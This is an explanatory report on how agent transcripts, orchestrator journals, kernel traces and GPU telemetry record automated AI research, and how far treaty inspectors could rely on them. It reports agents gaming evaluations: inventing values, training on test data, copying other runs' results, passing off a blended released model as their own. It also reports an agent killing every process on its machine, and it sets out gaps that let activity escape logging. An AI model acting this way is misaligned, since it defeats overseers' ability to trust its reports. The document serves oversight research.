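# What agent orchestration and scaffolding records capture about automated AI research and what they miss

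## How a research agent works and where its activity is recorded

Automated AI research is research on AI done by AI systems, which write training code, launch experiments, read the results and choose what to try next. The software that runs these systems keeps records, mainly so that engineers can trace faults and resume interrupted work. The records could also help a government that had signed an agreement to limit such research, because few other documents give such direct evidence of what another country's developers are using their computers for. But the government might not be able to rely on them, since the developer wrote the software that produces them.

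A language model by itself only generates text. It becomes a *research agent* when a program runs it in a loop and gives it tools to edit files, run other programs and read their output.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out whether a small language model learns better with a longer warm-up. The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) climbs from near zero to its full value. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a common set-up for this kind of task, nicknamed the "Karpathy loop" after an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent works unattended, edits a single file, and keeps only the changes that improve a fixed score. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) prints a version of this as a task text. In that version, the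 file is a training script called `train.py`, each training run is limited to five minutes, and the score is validation bits per byte. This is roughly the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen before, so lower is better.

The *scaffold*, the program around the model, acts first. It builds a prompt from the engineer's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model runs on *accelerators*, chips built for AI computation such as GPUs, often on shared servers some distance from the experiment. When the model replies, the scaffold adds an entry to its log. Inspect, the testing toolkit of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives these entries set fields. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the model's name, input messages, available tools and output, along with any error and the time the call finished.

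The reply in this case contains a sentence or two of commentary and a *tool call*, a structured request for an action. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of its Claude documentation, describes three fields: an identifier, the name of the tool and an input. Here the name might be `bash`, a command shell, and the input a command that changes the warm-up in `train.py` from 100 steps to 300. The file has not changed yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, must carry out the request.

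The scaffold parses the tool call and dispatches it. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calls this program a harness and reserves "scaffolding" for the prepared starting state of a task, though other writers use the two words interchangeably. According to the paper's glossary, software can log a tool call, replay it and trace it to a particular version of the program it invoked because the call, unlike free text, has a fixed structure.

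The command runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files, its own installed software and restricted network access. Editing a file uses the general-purpose processor, the *CPU*, and not the accelerator. The shell changes the line, prints the result and exits. The scaffold then copies the printed text into the next prompt, so that the model can continue, and into the *transcript*, the ordered record of one agent run's prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. In the transcript, the identifier links the result to the call that caused it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post on AISI's work, counts the original task instruction and the model's own commentary as part of the transcript. A reader is most likely to find a reason for what the agent did in those two parts.

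A second tool call starts the training run. On a single machine, the agent can run the script itself. Where many agents share many accelerators, it submits a job to an *orchestrator*, the software that starts, schedules and coordinates agents and experiments. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that four agents used for 104 hours to turn a small raw language model into a general assistant. The agent types a command in its sandbox, and a service outside the sandbox accepts the request, queues it, assigns GPUs and starts the job. The service writes the request in its journal before it starts anything, so the record survives if the machine fails. Submitting a program with its settings and hardware requirements is called an *experiment launch*.

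For five minutes, the CPU reads text from disk, packs it into batches and sends them to the accelerator, which does the arithmetic. The script then prints a score of, say, 0.981, against 0.984 for the old recipe (both figures are invented). The scaffold returns the score to the model, which outputs a recommendation to keep the change and one more call to save it. The loop then repeats or stops.

### The same ten minutes in three records

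The transcript and the orchestrator's journal come from the developer's own agent software. Two other layers of the machine can keep records of the same events. *Host-level tracing* is the operating system's account of processes, files and network connections, and *accelerator-level logging* consists of measurements taken at the AI chip. For the warm-up experiment they might look like this:

| Minutes | Transcript | Operating-system trace | Accelerator-level logging |
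|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The engineer's request; the model's remark that early training looks unstable; a call that edits `train.py` | The scaffold connects to the model's server; a shell starts and opens `train.py` for writing | Idle |
| 1–2 | A call that launches the run | A Python process starts and opens `train.py` and the data files | Memory fills, power begins to climb |
| 2–7 | No new entries | The process reads data and writes to a log file | Near-full use, high power, rising temperature |
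| 7–8 | The score, 0.981 against 0.984 | The Python process exits | A short burst for the final test, then idle |
| 8–10 | The model's verdict; a call that saves the change | Another connection to the model's server; a version-control program starts and writes files | Idle |

Someone reading the transcript can follow the experiment from the question to the change, the result and the decision. At hour 12 of the campaign that Zhou and colleagues ran, a program monitoring a training log woke one of the agents with a disappointing test result. The agent wrote a short script to count how many of the model's cut-off answers had fallen into endless repetition. It read the training library's source code to find where the library set the randomness of the model's answers, then wrote a replacement that removes the randomness from about a quarter of them. It explained why in a comment at the top of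 the new file. It then requested a new dataset and stopped the job that was running. An inspector, meaning an outside party that checks a developer's compliance without taking its word, would find the hypothesis, the evidence, the code and the launch in one passage.

The transcript records little about the steps that use the most computing. In that campaign, the median agent turn lasted four seconds, while a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours, and the agents' sessions spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs. Tool names also reveal little, because 97% of the calls ran a shell, so the reader needs the text of each command. Often that text only names a script, and the reader needs the script as well. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep four kinds of record: the journal of requests, the transcripts, the version history of each agent's files, and a lineage that links every trained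 model to the models it came from.

An operating-system trace records the requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Starting a process, opening a file and connecting to a network all require such a request, so a monitor at the kernel can list these events whichever tool the agent used. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind built for agents. It links each new process to its parent, so a program can be traced back to the agent that started it, even through several intermediate processes. The paper describes a gap between records of intent and records of action. When a scaffold's log shows a successful call to execute a script, an ordinary system monitor shows a shell process writing to a file, and neither entry alone is enough to tell a harmless script from a malicious one. In the warm-up example, the trace contains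 the name `train.py` and the time the shell opened it, but not the number that changed or the remark about unstable training.

Measurements from the accelerator reveal almost nothing about the experiment. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters available on every recent NVIDIA GPU, read once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. Ten minutes of readings produce 5,400 numbers, and collecting them requires no access to code, model weights or training data. NVIDIA also documents finer measurements, such as the share of clock cycles in which certain units of the chip are active, but these too are averages or fractions over an interval. A longer warm-up changes only the number by which the program scales its early updates.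 The chip still carries out the same operations in the same order, so the old and new recipes should leave practically identical readings. An inspector who had only those readings could conclude that something like training took place, but could not tell what the engineer wanted to learn from it.

### Why an outsider would want these records

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments that do not trust one another could check compliance with limits on AI research. Its setting is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works and which argues for an international halt to progress towards superintelligence. Under the treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China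 would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence. The treaty restricts research because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a cap on scale alone would protect less each year. The five-minute run above falls far below the lower threshold, so only the research rule could apply to it.

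The draft treaty would check compliance with that rule largely through people, using methods such as interviews and whistleblowing. This task is bounded while people do the research, since Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, with rare skills. But Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time such a treaty enters into force, while noting that humans remain important for now. The campaign that Zhou and colleagues ran shows that AI systems can do research on a modest scale with people only setting the goal and keeping the machines running, without giving research advice.

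Automation makes an inspector's task harder in one respect, because anyone who has a capable model can copy it, and the copies are considerably harder to find than human researchers, especially if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware. Most violators today would need both experts and chips, but once models are good enough at research, they would need only the chips. Scher considers the hardest problem then to be a secret data center that no inspector knows about. Records kept by scaffolds and orchestrators would not help there, because nobody would hand them over. They are relevant to developers that have declared themselves and accepted some form of inspection, which is also the setting for many of the 28 mechanisms that Scher catalogues.

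Automation may make checking easier for those developers. Scher observes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and normative objections than the same monitoring of people. A state that demanded a verbatim record of everything a human researcher read, wrote and tried in a working day would meet serious and justified resistance. A scaffold routinely assembles much the same record of an agent, because it has to feed earlier steps back to the model. Some objections still apply, since transcripts contain instructions typed by employees and many trade secrets. The draft treaty lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of verification.

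### Meaning, completeness and integrity

An inspector who receives such records has to check whether they show what the activity was for (*meaning*), whether they cover everything that happened (*completeness*), and whether their contents are true and unaltered (*integrity*). Records that pass one check can still fail another. An accelerator log could be accurate to the second and have no gaps, but still not distinguish the warm-up test from any other short training run. A transcript could be detailed and accurate, but be the only one out of a hundred that the developer chose to release.

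A single transcript may not show what an experiment was for. The warm-up test might serve a small translation model or the developer's next flagship, and the agent that ran it may never have been told which. To find out, an inspector may need the earlier runs, the model's lineage or the engineer's wider plan. Whether the test counts as restricted research also depends on how a treaty defines the term, and Scher leaves that definition open.

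Records can be incomplete without any bad intent. The system that Zhou and colleagues built saves its journal, transcripts and file histories to durable storage, but not the large files that agents leave on a machine's local disk. The final model descended from 108 datasets that the agents had built, and by the time the researchers tried to scan them after the campaign, 30 had been lost along with the machines that held them. The researchers could still tell what those 30 were made from, but could not inspect the files. The gap would be larger if an engineer typed the training command by hand, outside any scaffold, or ran a second scaffold with logging switched off, because the transcripts given to an inspector would contain no sign of either.

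Either the agent or the developer might falsify the record. The sandbox offers some protection against the agent. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, services outside the sandbox write the journal and score the models, but the agents write their own notes and code comments, so a stated reason is still the agent's own account. This arrangement doesn't protect an inspector against the developer, who controls the services, the storage and the clock that stamps each entry. A developer who wanted to pass off a training run as a routine test of a finished model could have its software write the wrong label from the start, making the entry false without anyone altering it.

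## What ResearchGym and Experiment OS write down

A developer shapes the record by deciding which actions produce an entry. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) let agents work freely and saved the resulting conversation, commands and files. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead required agents to run experiments through Experiment OS, a fixed set of commands that store each step as a structured record.

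### ResearchGym's transcripts

ResearchGym tests whether agents can carry a research project from idea to result. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers that earned distinctions at AI conferences in 2025. They kept each paper's data, scoring code and older methods, but removed its new method. An agent then had 12 to 24 hours on a single GPU to beat the older methods with its own idea. In one task, it had to find a better way to split chemical names and formulas into the short units that a language model processes. The main agent, RG-Agent, used OpenAI's GPT-5 and beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so the score is mostly of historical interest, but the paper describes its record-keeping in unusual detail.

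RG-Agent runs on Inspect, the toolkit whose model-call entries appeared in the warm-up example. Inspect nests those entries inside larger units, and UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* lists four levels: the evaluation, the samples within it (each roughly one attempt at one task), and the messages and events within each sample. ResearchGym saves the whole conversation both in Inspect's compressed format and as readable text, and adds several files of its own.

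| Part of the record | Contents | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Research goal, limits on the experiment, scores to beat | What the developer asked for |
| Messages | The model's text and the replies it received | The agent's stated plan and reasons |
| Tool calls and results | Shell commands, file edits, web searches and their output | What the agent tried and what came back |
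| Model events | Model name, settings, available tools, retries, use of a cache, raw request | Which model did the work, and whether a reply was new or came from storage |
| `metadata.json` | Task, agent, model, budget, time limit, parent run | Whether this run continued an earlier one |
| `plan.json`, `status.json` | The execution plan and the stage the run reached | Whether a run failed or never started |
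| Raw program output | Printed text and error messages | Crashes and set-up failures missing from the conversation |
| Version history | The agent's files at each saved point | The code as it stood at that moment |

These parts are most useful when an inspector can check one against another. In a reinforcement-learning task, the researchers gave an agent a hint about the method they had withheld. The agent planned to train on synthetic experience generated by a model, but the logged count of synthetic examples was zero at every checkpoint because the generator never produced anything. Someone who read only the plan would have thought the agent had tested the idea.

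The names agents give their methods are poor evidence too. In a task on teaching a model new categories without losing the old ones, four agents proposed methods called SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA. All four combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier categories. To count a developer's lines of research, an inspector would have to compare the code.

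A transcript can also be wrong about what the machine was doing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started a training run in ResearchGym whose log file stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked the file six times between 20:46 and 22:13. It noted that the timestamp was stuck, suggested that the output might be waiting in a buffer, and recommended more patience, but the training had crashed. The transcript accurately records what the agent wrote, but an estimate of that day's training time based on it would be off by many hours.

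Reading all this by hand is impractical because some logs run past 40 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Garikaparthi and colleagues built a second agent to look for cheating in the transcripts, file changes and version histories. It passed 15 runs, marked 15 as suspicious and sent 16 for human review, at an average cost of 59 cents a run. These figures include a handful of test runs, some of which the researchers had doctored. They checked the suspicious runs by hand and found real cheating in every one, though the agent may have missed other cases. The price suggests that an inspector with full access could afford to have the logs read. But the auditing agent was looking for faked results, and it had the original task and scoring code to compare against. ResearchGym did not test the different task of working out which larger project an experiment belongs to.

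Ordinary engineering choices weaken the record in places. When a conversation reaches about 140,000 tokens, the scaffold asks the model for a summary, clears the conversation and continues from the summary, so the reasons behind a later decision may rest on a paraphrase. The scaffold reminds agents to save their files to the version history but does not force them to, though it also logs individual edits. If a run crashes during a tool call, the scaffold removes the unfinished call before resuming the conversation. The command may already have changed something, so an inspector would want both the transcript from before the crash and the one the agent resumed from.

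UK AISI's changelog for Inspect lists a fix to "prevent agent commands from bypassing transcript recording and output checks". Before that fix, some commands could evidently run without being recorded in the transcript, whatever the developer intended, so an inspector would need to know which version of Inspect produced a log. A correctly formatted log also doesn't prove that a run took place, because UK AISI supplies a function for writing Inspect logs as well as one for reading them.

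### Capture by swapping a library

Transcripts are mainly for reading after a run. ResearchGym uses Langfuse to follow a run as it happens. Langfuse displays an agent's activity as a tree of *spans*, each a timed record of one step. In an example from Langfuse, one span covers the whole agent run and contains smaller spans for a tool call and the model calls.

ResearchGym collects the model calls by replacing `openai`, the package that Python programs normally import to send requests to OpenAI's models. Python keeps a table of the packages that a running program has already loaded and checks it first at each import. Before ResearchGym loads Inspect, it puts Langfuse's modified copy of the package into this table under the name `openai`, so Inspect imports the copy and works as usual. The copy passes each request to OpenAI and also saves the request, the reply, the token counts, the delay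 and any error. The replacement has to come first because code that had already imported the original package would keep using it.

Garikaparthi and colleagues describe this as capturing "all LLM calls". It does capture RG-Agent's own conversation with GPT-5, but it can miss other model calls that a research agent causes. The table belongs to a single running program, so if the agent uses its shell to start a separate Python script, that script has its own table and loads the ordinary `openai` package. A script can also avoid the package altogether by contacting a model another way, such as with the command-line program `curl`, or by loading a model onto the local GPU, in which case no request leaves the machine.

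ResearchGym's agents could have called other models from their own scripts. They had a shell, full administrator rights inside their environment and a key for Hugging Face, a site that hosts thousands of models. If an agent had run a script that put a thousand questions to one of those models, Langfuse would have captured the agent's request to run the script and, on the next turn, whatever the script printed. It would not have captured the thousand calls, though an inspector who also had the script could see that it was written to make them.

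Research agents often make such calls to have one model write training data for another. Du and colleagues let their agents call two outside models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, at up to two million tokens a minute. An average RG-Agent run used about 15 million tokens. At the maximum rate, a data-writing script would use that many in under eight minutes, so calls outside an agent's main conversation could easily use more tokens than those inside it.

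ResearchGym also tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, separate programs that contact models through their own code. Swapping a package inside ResearchGym's program doesn't affect them, so the researchers had to rely on what the two products reported. Both reported the cost only at the end of a whole turn. After repeated failures, Codex could silently abandon its conversation and start a new one, which the researchers detected by watching for an unexpected change in the conversation's identifier.

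Even calls that Langfuse captures can go missing. The modified package holds entries in memory, sends them in batches and sends the last batch just before the program exits. If someone kills the program by force, that last batch is never sent. In one ResearchGym run, Claude Code, trying to clean up duplicate processes, ran a command that killed every Python program on the machine, including its own. Logging can also stop without visible sign, as happened to OpenAI's audit logs between November 2025 and February 2026.

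### Experiments as typed events

RSI-Master's agents do a narrower job than ResearchGym's. They improve a raw language model through further training. They find or write data, train the model, test it and decide what to try next. In the main experiments, they had 12 hours and one GPU. A Main Agent assigns research directions, several Workers run the experiments, and Reviewers check the Workers' conclusions against the evidence.

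Workers and Reviewers handle experiments through Experiment OS. Each of its commands has a *schema*, a fixed format that sets the type of operation, the inputs it needs and the records it must produce. Running a command creates a *typed event*. A Worker registers a dataset with `worker_add_data` and launches training and testing with `worker_submit`. When a job finishes, `state_sync_results` copies the results from disk into the shared record, and a Reviewer adds its report with `reviewer_submit_review`. Du and colleagues count 31 core tools and 22 connectors to outside sources.

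| Category | Number | What the tools do |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | 6 | Register, list and inspect datasets |
| Execution and state | 13 | Submit experiments, approve training, collect results, check the remaining budget |
| Research and evidence | 8 | Store claims, candidate directions and predictions; compare test results |
| Review management | 4 | Open an experiment's files, save and retrieve reviews |
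| External discovery | 22 | Search datasets, code, papers and the web |

Du and colleagues restrict agents in this way because, they argue, the behaviour of agents that can do anything on a machine is hard to observe, compare and audit. Agents can also raise their scores without improving the training, for example by editing the test. In a long run with many agents, ordinary logs do not record which experiment built on which, so later agents cannot find and use earlier work.

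Experiment OS therefore keeps its experiments in a graph. Each experiment is a record with four parts,

$$z = (\theta^{\text{in}}, a, \theta^{\text{out}}, e),$$

where θ<sup>in</sup> is the model before training, *a* is the action (including its data and settings), θ<sup>out</sup> is the model afterwards and *e* is the evidence: test scores, analyses and reviews. A link connects two experiments when the second starts from the model that the first produced. Anyone with the graph can start from a finished model and follow the links back to the original. Each record also carries the name of the Worker responsible and a status, either accepted or flagged. Du and colleagues call the store append-only because events never remove records from it, but an event can update the evidence attached to an existing experiment. An inspector would want the earlier versions of that evidence as well.

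Typed events make some questions much easier to answer. Du and colleagues could sort RSI-Master's calls into categories and count them, while anyone reading the transcripts of the campaign that Zhou and colleagues ran had to interpret shell commands one by one. From the fourth fifth of a run's progress to the last, training launches rose from 277 to 373 and calls that only monitored jobs fell from 732 to 695. Du and colleagues could not tell whether rival systems changed direction as often, because those systems do not provide comparable logs. An inspector comparing two developers with different scaffolds would have the same difficulty.

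Agents also cheated less when they worked through Experiment OS. The paper's "hacking rate" is the share of submitted experiments with at least one violation, such as training on test questions. It fell from 8.2% to 4.7% for Claude Code and from 32.9% to 10.5% for Codex, and was 0.0% for the full RSI-Master system. An AI auditor searched for violations and human experts rechecked each one it found, so the rates could be too low if the auditor missed any. The remaining violations occurred in systems that were using the structured commands, so an inspector can't assume that a correctly registered dataset is free of test answers.

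Developers may want such records for their own purposes. Removing Experiment OS lowered RSI-Master's average score across seven tests from 54.5 to 46.7. Adding Experiment OS to Claude Code raised its average by about as much, though Codex's average barely changed. If structured records help agents do better research, inspectors may find that some developers already keep them.

### One experiment recorded both ways

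Suppose an agent trains a small model on 20,000 mathematics problems to see whether its reasoning improves. With a shell, the agent writes a script and runs `bash train_maths.sh`. In Experiment OS, it registers the problems as a dataset and submits an experiment that refers to them. The training itself could be identical, but the two records would differ:

| Question | Shell command in a transcript | Typed events in Experiment OS |
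|---|---|---|
| Which model did the training start from? | A file path inside the script | The input model, with a link to the experiment that made it |
| What data did it use? | Another path; the file may have changed since | A registered dataset, with a hash |
| What were the settings? | In the script or a file it reads | Stored with the action |
| What was the result? | Whatever the agent chose to print | The output model and its test scores |
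| Why did the agent run it? | Any commentary before the call | The Worker's assigned direction, and a prediction if that option is on |
| What else did the program do? | No entry | No entry |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can use it to check that the dataset on disk is the one the developer registered. But the command that registers a dataset makes copying the file optional, so an inspector could have a hash with no file to compare it to.

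One of the comparison runs shows why the first row of the table can matter. Kimi Agent Swarm had to improve a raw model through training. It submitted a blend of several of its own trained versions and the finished model that the original developer had already released, with the finished model making up 20% of the mixture. Someone who saw only the score would think the research had succeeded. The paper's audit rules require the full chain of parent models, the training commands and any scripts that merged models, so that an auditor can establish what happened.

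But the typed record can record only the actions its designers expected. If an agent starts training by some route other than `worker_submit`, Experiment OS has no event for it, while a transcript of shell commands would include the command that started it. The shell transcript is harder to read but includes more unexpected actions. Zhou and colleagues kept both a journal of requests and full transcripts, which seems better for an inspector than either alone, though neither covers what a program does once it is running.

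### What the model was given

To explain an agent's choice, an inspector needs to know what text the model received, some of which may never appear on a user's screen. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built a research tool called TRACE to capture this text. TRACE runs on Pi, an open-source scaffold, and attaches a logger at several points in Pi's loop. The logger saves the complete text that the scaffold assembles before each model call, the exact request it sends, the definition of every tool, every tool call and all changes to files in the agent's workspace. It also saves the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported, since these can differ.

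Hagar's experiment shows why the full text matters, although it wasn't about AI research. Six models gave a total of 3,000 answers to questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results for each question. In some trials, the scaffold inserted a short "memory" about the user in a hidden message just before the question. When the memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article with false or conspiratorial claims in 54% of its answers, compared with 24% without a memory. A log of only the visible question and answer would show the change in behaviour but not its cause. A research agent might likewise work from a standing instruction that names the product its experiments are for. Inspect's model events would capture that instruction too, but a log made from the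 agent's visible conversation might not.

TRACE does not expose the logger to the agent, so the agent has less opportunity to react to it. Whether this also protects the logs depends on where they are stored. Pi gives its agents a shell by default, and agents with a shell can look through files outside their task. In an early ResearchGym run, Claude Code searched the machine's disk, found folders from five earlier runs and copied their results into its own work. The researchers later isolated the runs from one another. An agent with that much access might also find its own log files, so storing them on another machine would be safer than hiding the logger.

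TRACE offers no comparable protection against its operator. A researcher can replace the model with a script of prepared replies to test an experiment cheaply, and TRACE still produces a detailed log of prompts, tool calls and file changes, even though no model took part in the run. A developer could do the same with its own scaffold to deceive an inspector. TRACE also can't show what commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex send to their models, because Hagar did not try to reproduce those products. To get records this complete from a developer's internal scaffold, an inspector would need the developer to build the logger into it.

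### What logging tools cover, and what they leave off

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, surveyed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, of which 16 are mainly about how to produce logs. They sort the 16 by whether each method records at the level of the whole run, the single call to a model or tool (*invocation*), or the exchange between agents or components (*communication*). Existing methods commonly record single calls and link them to their run. They record communication less consistently, and the survey cites four methods that track which agent passed what to which. This gap would matter for a system like RSI-Master, in which a Main Agent sets the direction, because an inspector could have a detailed log from each Worker and still not know what plan connected them.

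Coverage is thinner for the reasons behind an action. Wang and colleagues cite two methods that record an agent's reasoning and three that record its permissions. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), one of the two reasoning methods, describes software that wraps chosen functions in an agent's code and logs when each one starts, finishes or fails, with a summary of its inputs and outputs. The software logs reasoning only when the model's reply contains a marked section for it. A reply without the markers still passes through, so a missing reasoning entry does not mean the model produced no reasons.

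Most of the 16 methods work from inside the agent's own software, as ResearchGym's do. The survey cites four that observe from outside, for example at a network gateway or, in AgentSight's case, at the operating system's kernel. Only two combine detailed records from inside with the outside view, which is harder for an agent's software to avoid. Wang and colleagues also warn that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that nobody captured at the time. Some tools reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is the tool's inference, not something the agent produced.

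Research prototypes may record more than everyday software does. Many companies use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how programs report their activity, which now has conventions for AI models and agents. According to the software company OpenObserve, the core fields for a model call include the type of operation, the provider, the model requested, the model that answered and the number of tokens in and out. Prompt and reply text is optional. A 2025 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* states that fields with user input or model output "SHOULD NOT be captured by default", partly because sending so much data could slow the application. OpenObserve gives privacy as another reason, since prompts often contain personal details.

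These defaults are sensible for a company that wants to track costs and delays, but they would leave an inspector with very little. For the warm-up experiment, the core fields would show that an agent called a certain model several times and how many tokens each call used, but not the engineer's question or the change to the learning rate. ResearchGym also logs its model calls through OpenTelemetry, and its logs include the full text only because ResearchGym was set up to capture it.

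The conventions are also still changing. TrueFoundry, another software company, lists separate operations for creating an agent, invoking it, planning, and executing a tool, but says they are all still in development. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, existing tools should keep producing the older version of the format unless a user switches to the new one. Two teams at the same company could therefore both follow the standard and still log the same action under different field names.

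Greptime (2026) shows that one line of code turns on this kind of logging for OpenAI's Python package, but capturing the text requires a further setting. If an agreement required only "OpenTelemetry-compliant agent logs", a developer could leave that setting off and hand over model names and token counts without the text. The agreement would have to name the required events and fields. Because the developer decides what becomes an event, an inspector would also need the scaffold's source code and settings, and a list of the programs that run outside it.

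## What outside evaluators found by reading agent logs

A complete transcript helps an inspector only if someone can read it correctly. In 2026, three teams that did not build the models published studies of agent logs. They ran the agents themselves, so they had full logs and knew each agent's task. An inspector who received a developer's logs might have neither advantage.

A transcript contains evidence of different strengths. A tool call and its result are *recorded actions*. The text an agent writes between calls is the *agent's statement*, which may be wrong. A reader usually has to infer the *purpose* of an action. Suppose an agent opens a web page that contains the answer to its test, then writes that it will not use the answer. The log records both the visit and the statement, but the reader has to infer whether the agent was looking for the answer or found it by accident.

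### Behaviour that a score hides

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of logged model calls.

The researchers searched the logs with Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviour that the user describes. They uploaded 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks after removing redundant entries left by the logging software. For each benchmark, they wrote questions about whether the agent followed instructions, used its tools properly, corrected its mistakes, checked its results, ran into faults in its environment, or cheated. They refined each question, usually into a decision tree in plain English,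 and had GPT-5 apply it to the transcripts. On a web-research benchmark, for example, GPT-5 had to answer yes if the agent checked its key results against an independent second source before finishing.

The search found behaviour that the scores did not show. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published studies by running the original code. After a script produced errors, an agent using DeepSeek V3 edited it to insert invented values. An agent using o4-mini, asked to report a label from a chart, looked for it in the source code without running anything. In an airline customer-service benchmark, an agent made a purchase with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment. Benchmarks often give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that does real damage.

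In eight cases, agents found the answers to their tests online, on Hugging Face or in a research paper. The study's abstract describes agents as searching for the benchmark "instead of solving a task", but in two of the three examples printed in the study, the agent found the answer and continued without using it. An inspector who counted every visit to such a page as cheating would have misjudged those two runs.

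In one of the most serious discoveries, log analysis showed that the official scaffold for the airline benchmark put worked examples into each prompt, some of which were real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on the runs when they found this, and they discarded the results. As with the hidden memories in Hagar's experiment, the evidence was in the text that the scaffold sent to the model, not in the agents' tool calls.

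Logs can also mislead a reader about which model did the work. On the day a new version of DeepSeek R1 came out, Together AI, a company that hosts models, began serving it under the old version's name. Logs from before and after the switch would show the same model name, even though different versions produced the replies.

### Why two research projects failed

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to grade the agents' work, because open-ended research has no simple score. Their team, CRUX, includes several of the people behind the leaderboard. CRUX gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. CRUX calls this method a *shadow evaluation*.

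One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect, without the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. The papers' original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. They then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, although they knew an AI had written them.

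Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model calls, a separate GPU budget, a virtual machine and open web access. The researchers stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Apart from the bug, the agents handled the engineering without help, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. The experts still gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One expert objected that an agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after a few it tried had failed.

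The experts could find such faults in the finished papers. The logs also showed when the agents had made their main decisions and what else they could have tried. Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the logs recorded | What the researchers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement | The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets | They had no clear idea of what a good conference paper needs |
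| Uncreative response to criticism | In 15 rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance; the agents mostly narrowed their claims or added caveats | They could not redesign a weak study |
| Poor backtracking | One agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, with over 100 hours left | They did not recognise that the project needed a fresh start |
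| Poor awareness of resources | The agents checked their budgets often, but both left more than half of their model budget unspent | They had little sense of how much they could do in an hour |
| Forgotten instructions | One agent planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five; both exceeded the page limit | They lost track of instructions as the scaffold condensed long conversations |

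The recorded facts are much firmer than the explanations. The scaffold bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other. The agent lost some of its context with each restart, which could explain some of the forgotten instructions. The researchers doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different counts. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. The study's coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or stuck to early conclusions too rigidly.

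To test whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex instead of OpenClaw. The new agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. Its one improvement was finding a dataset with real changes on which to test its detector, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers fairly classify both this and the earlier underspending as poor awareness of resources, but a category that covers opposite behaviours doesn't reveal much about their cause.

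Both models now have stronger successors, so these runs are better evidence of what a reader can learn from logs than of what current agents can do.

### Claims of finished work

An agent's report can also describe work that the agent never did. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories. The problems came from fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and machine learning, and all of them required only code. Each agent received an existing paper and a direction for follow-up research, and had to submit a new paper with its code and logs. An AI judge graded the submissions against checklists that the scientists had edited.

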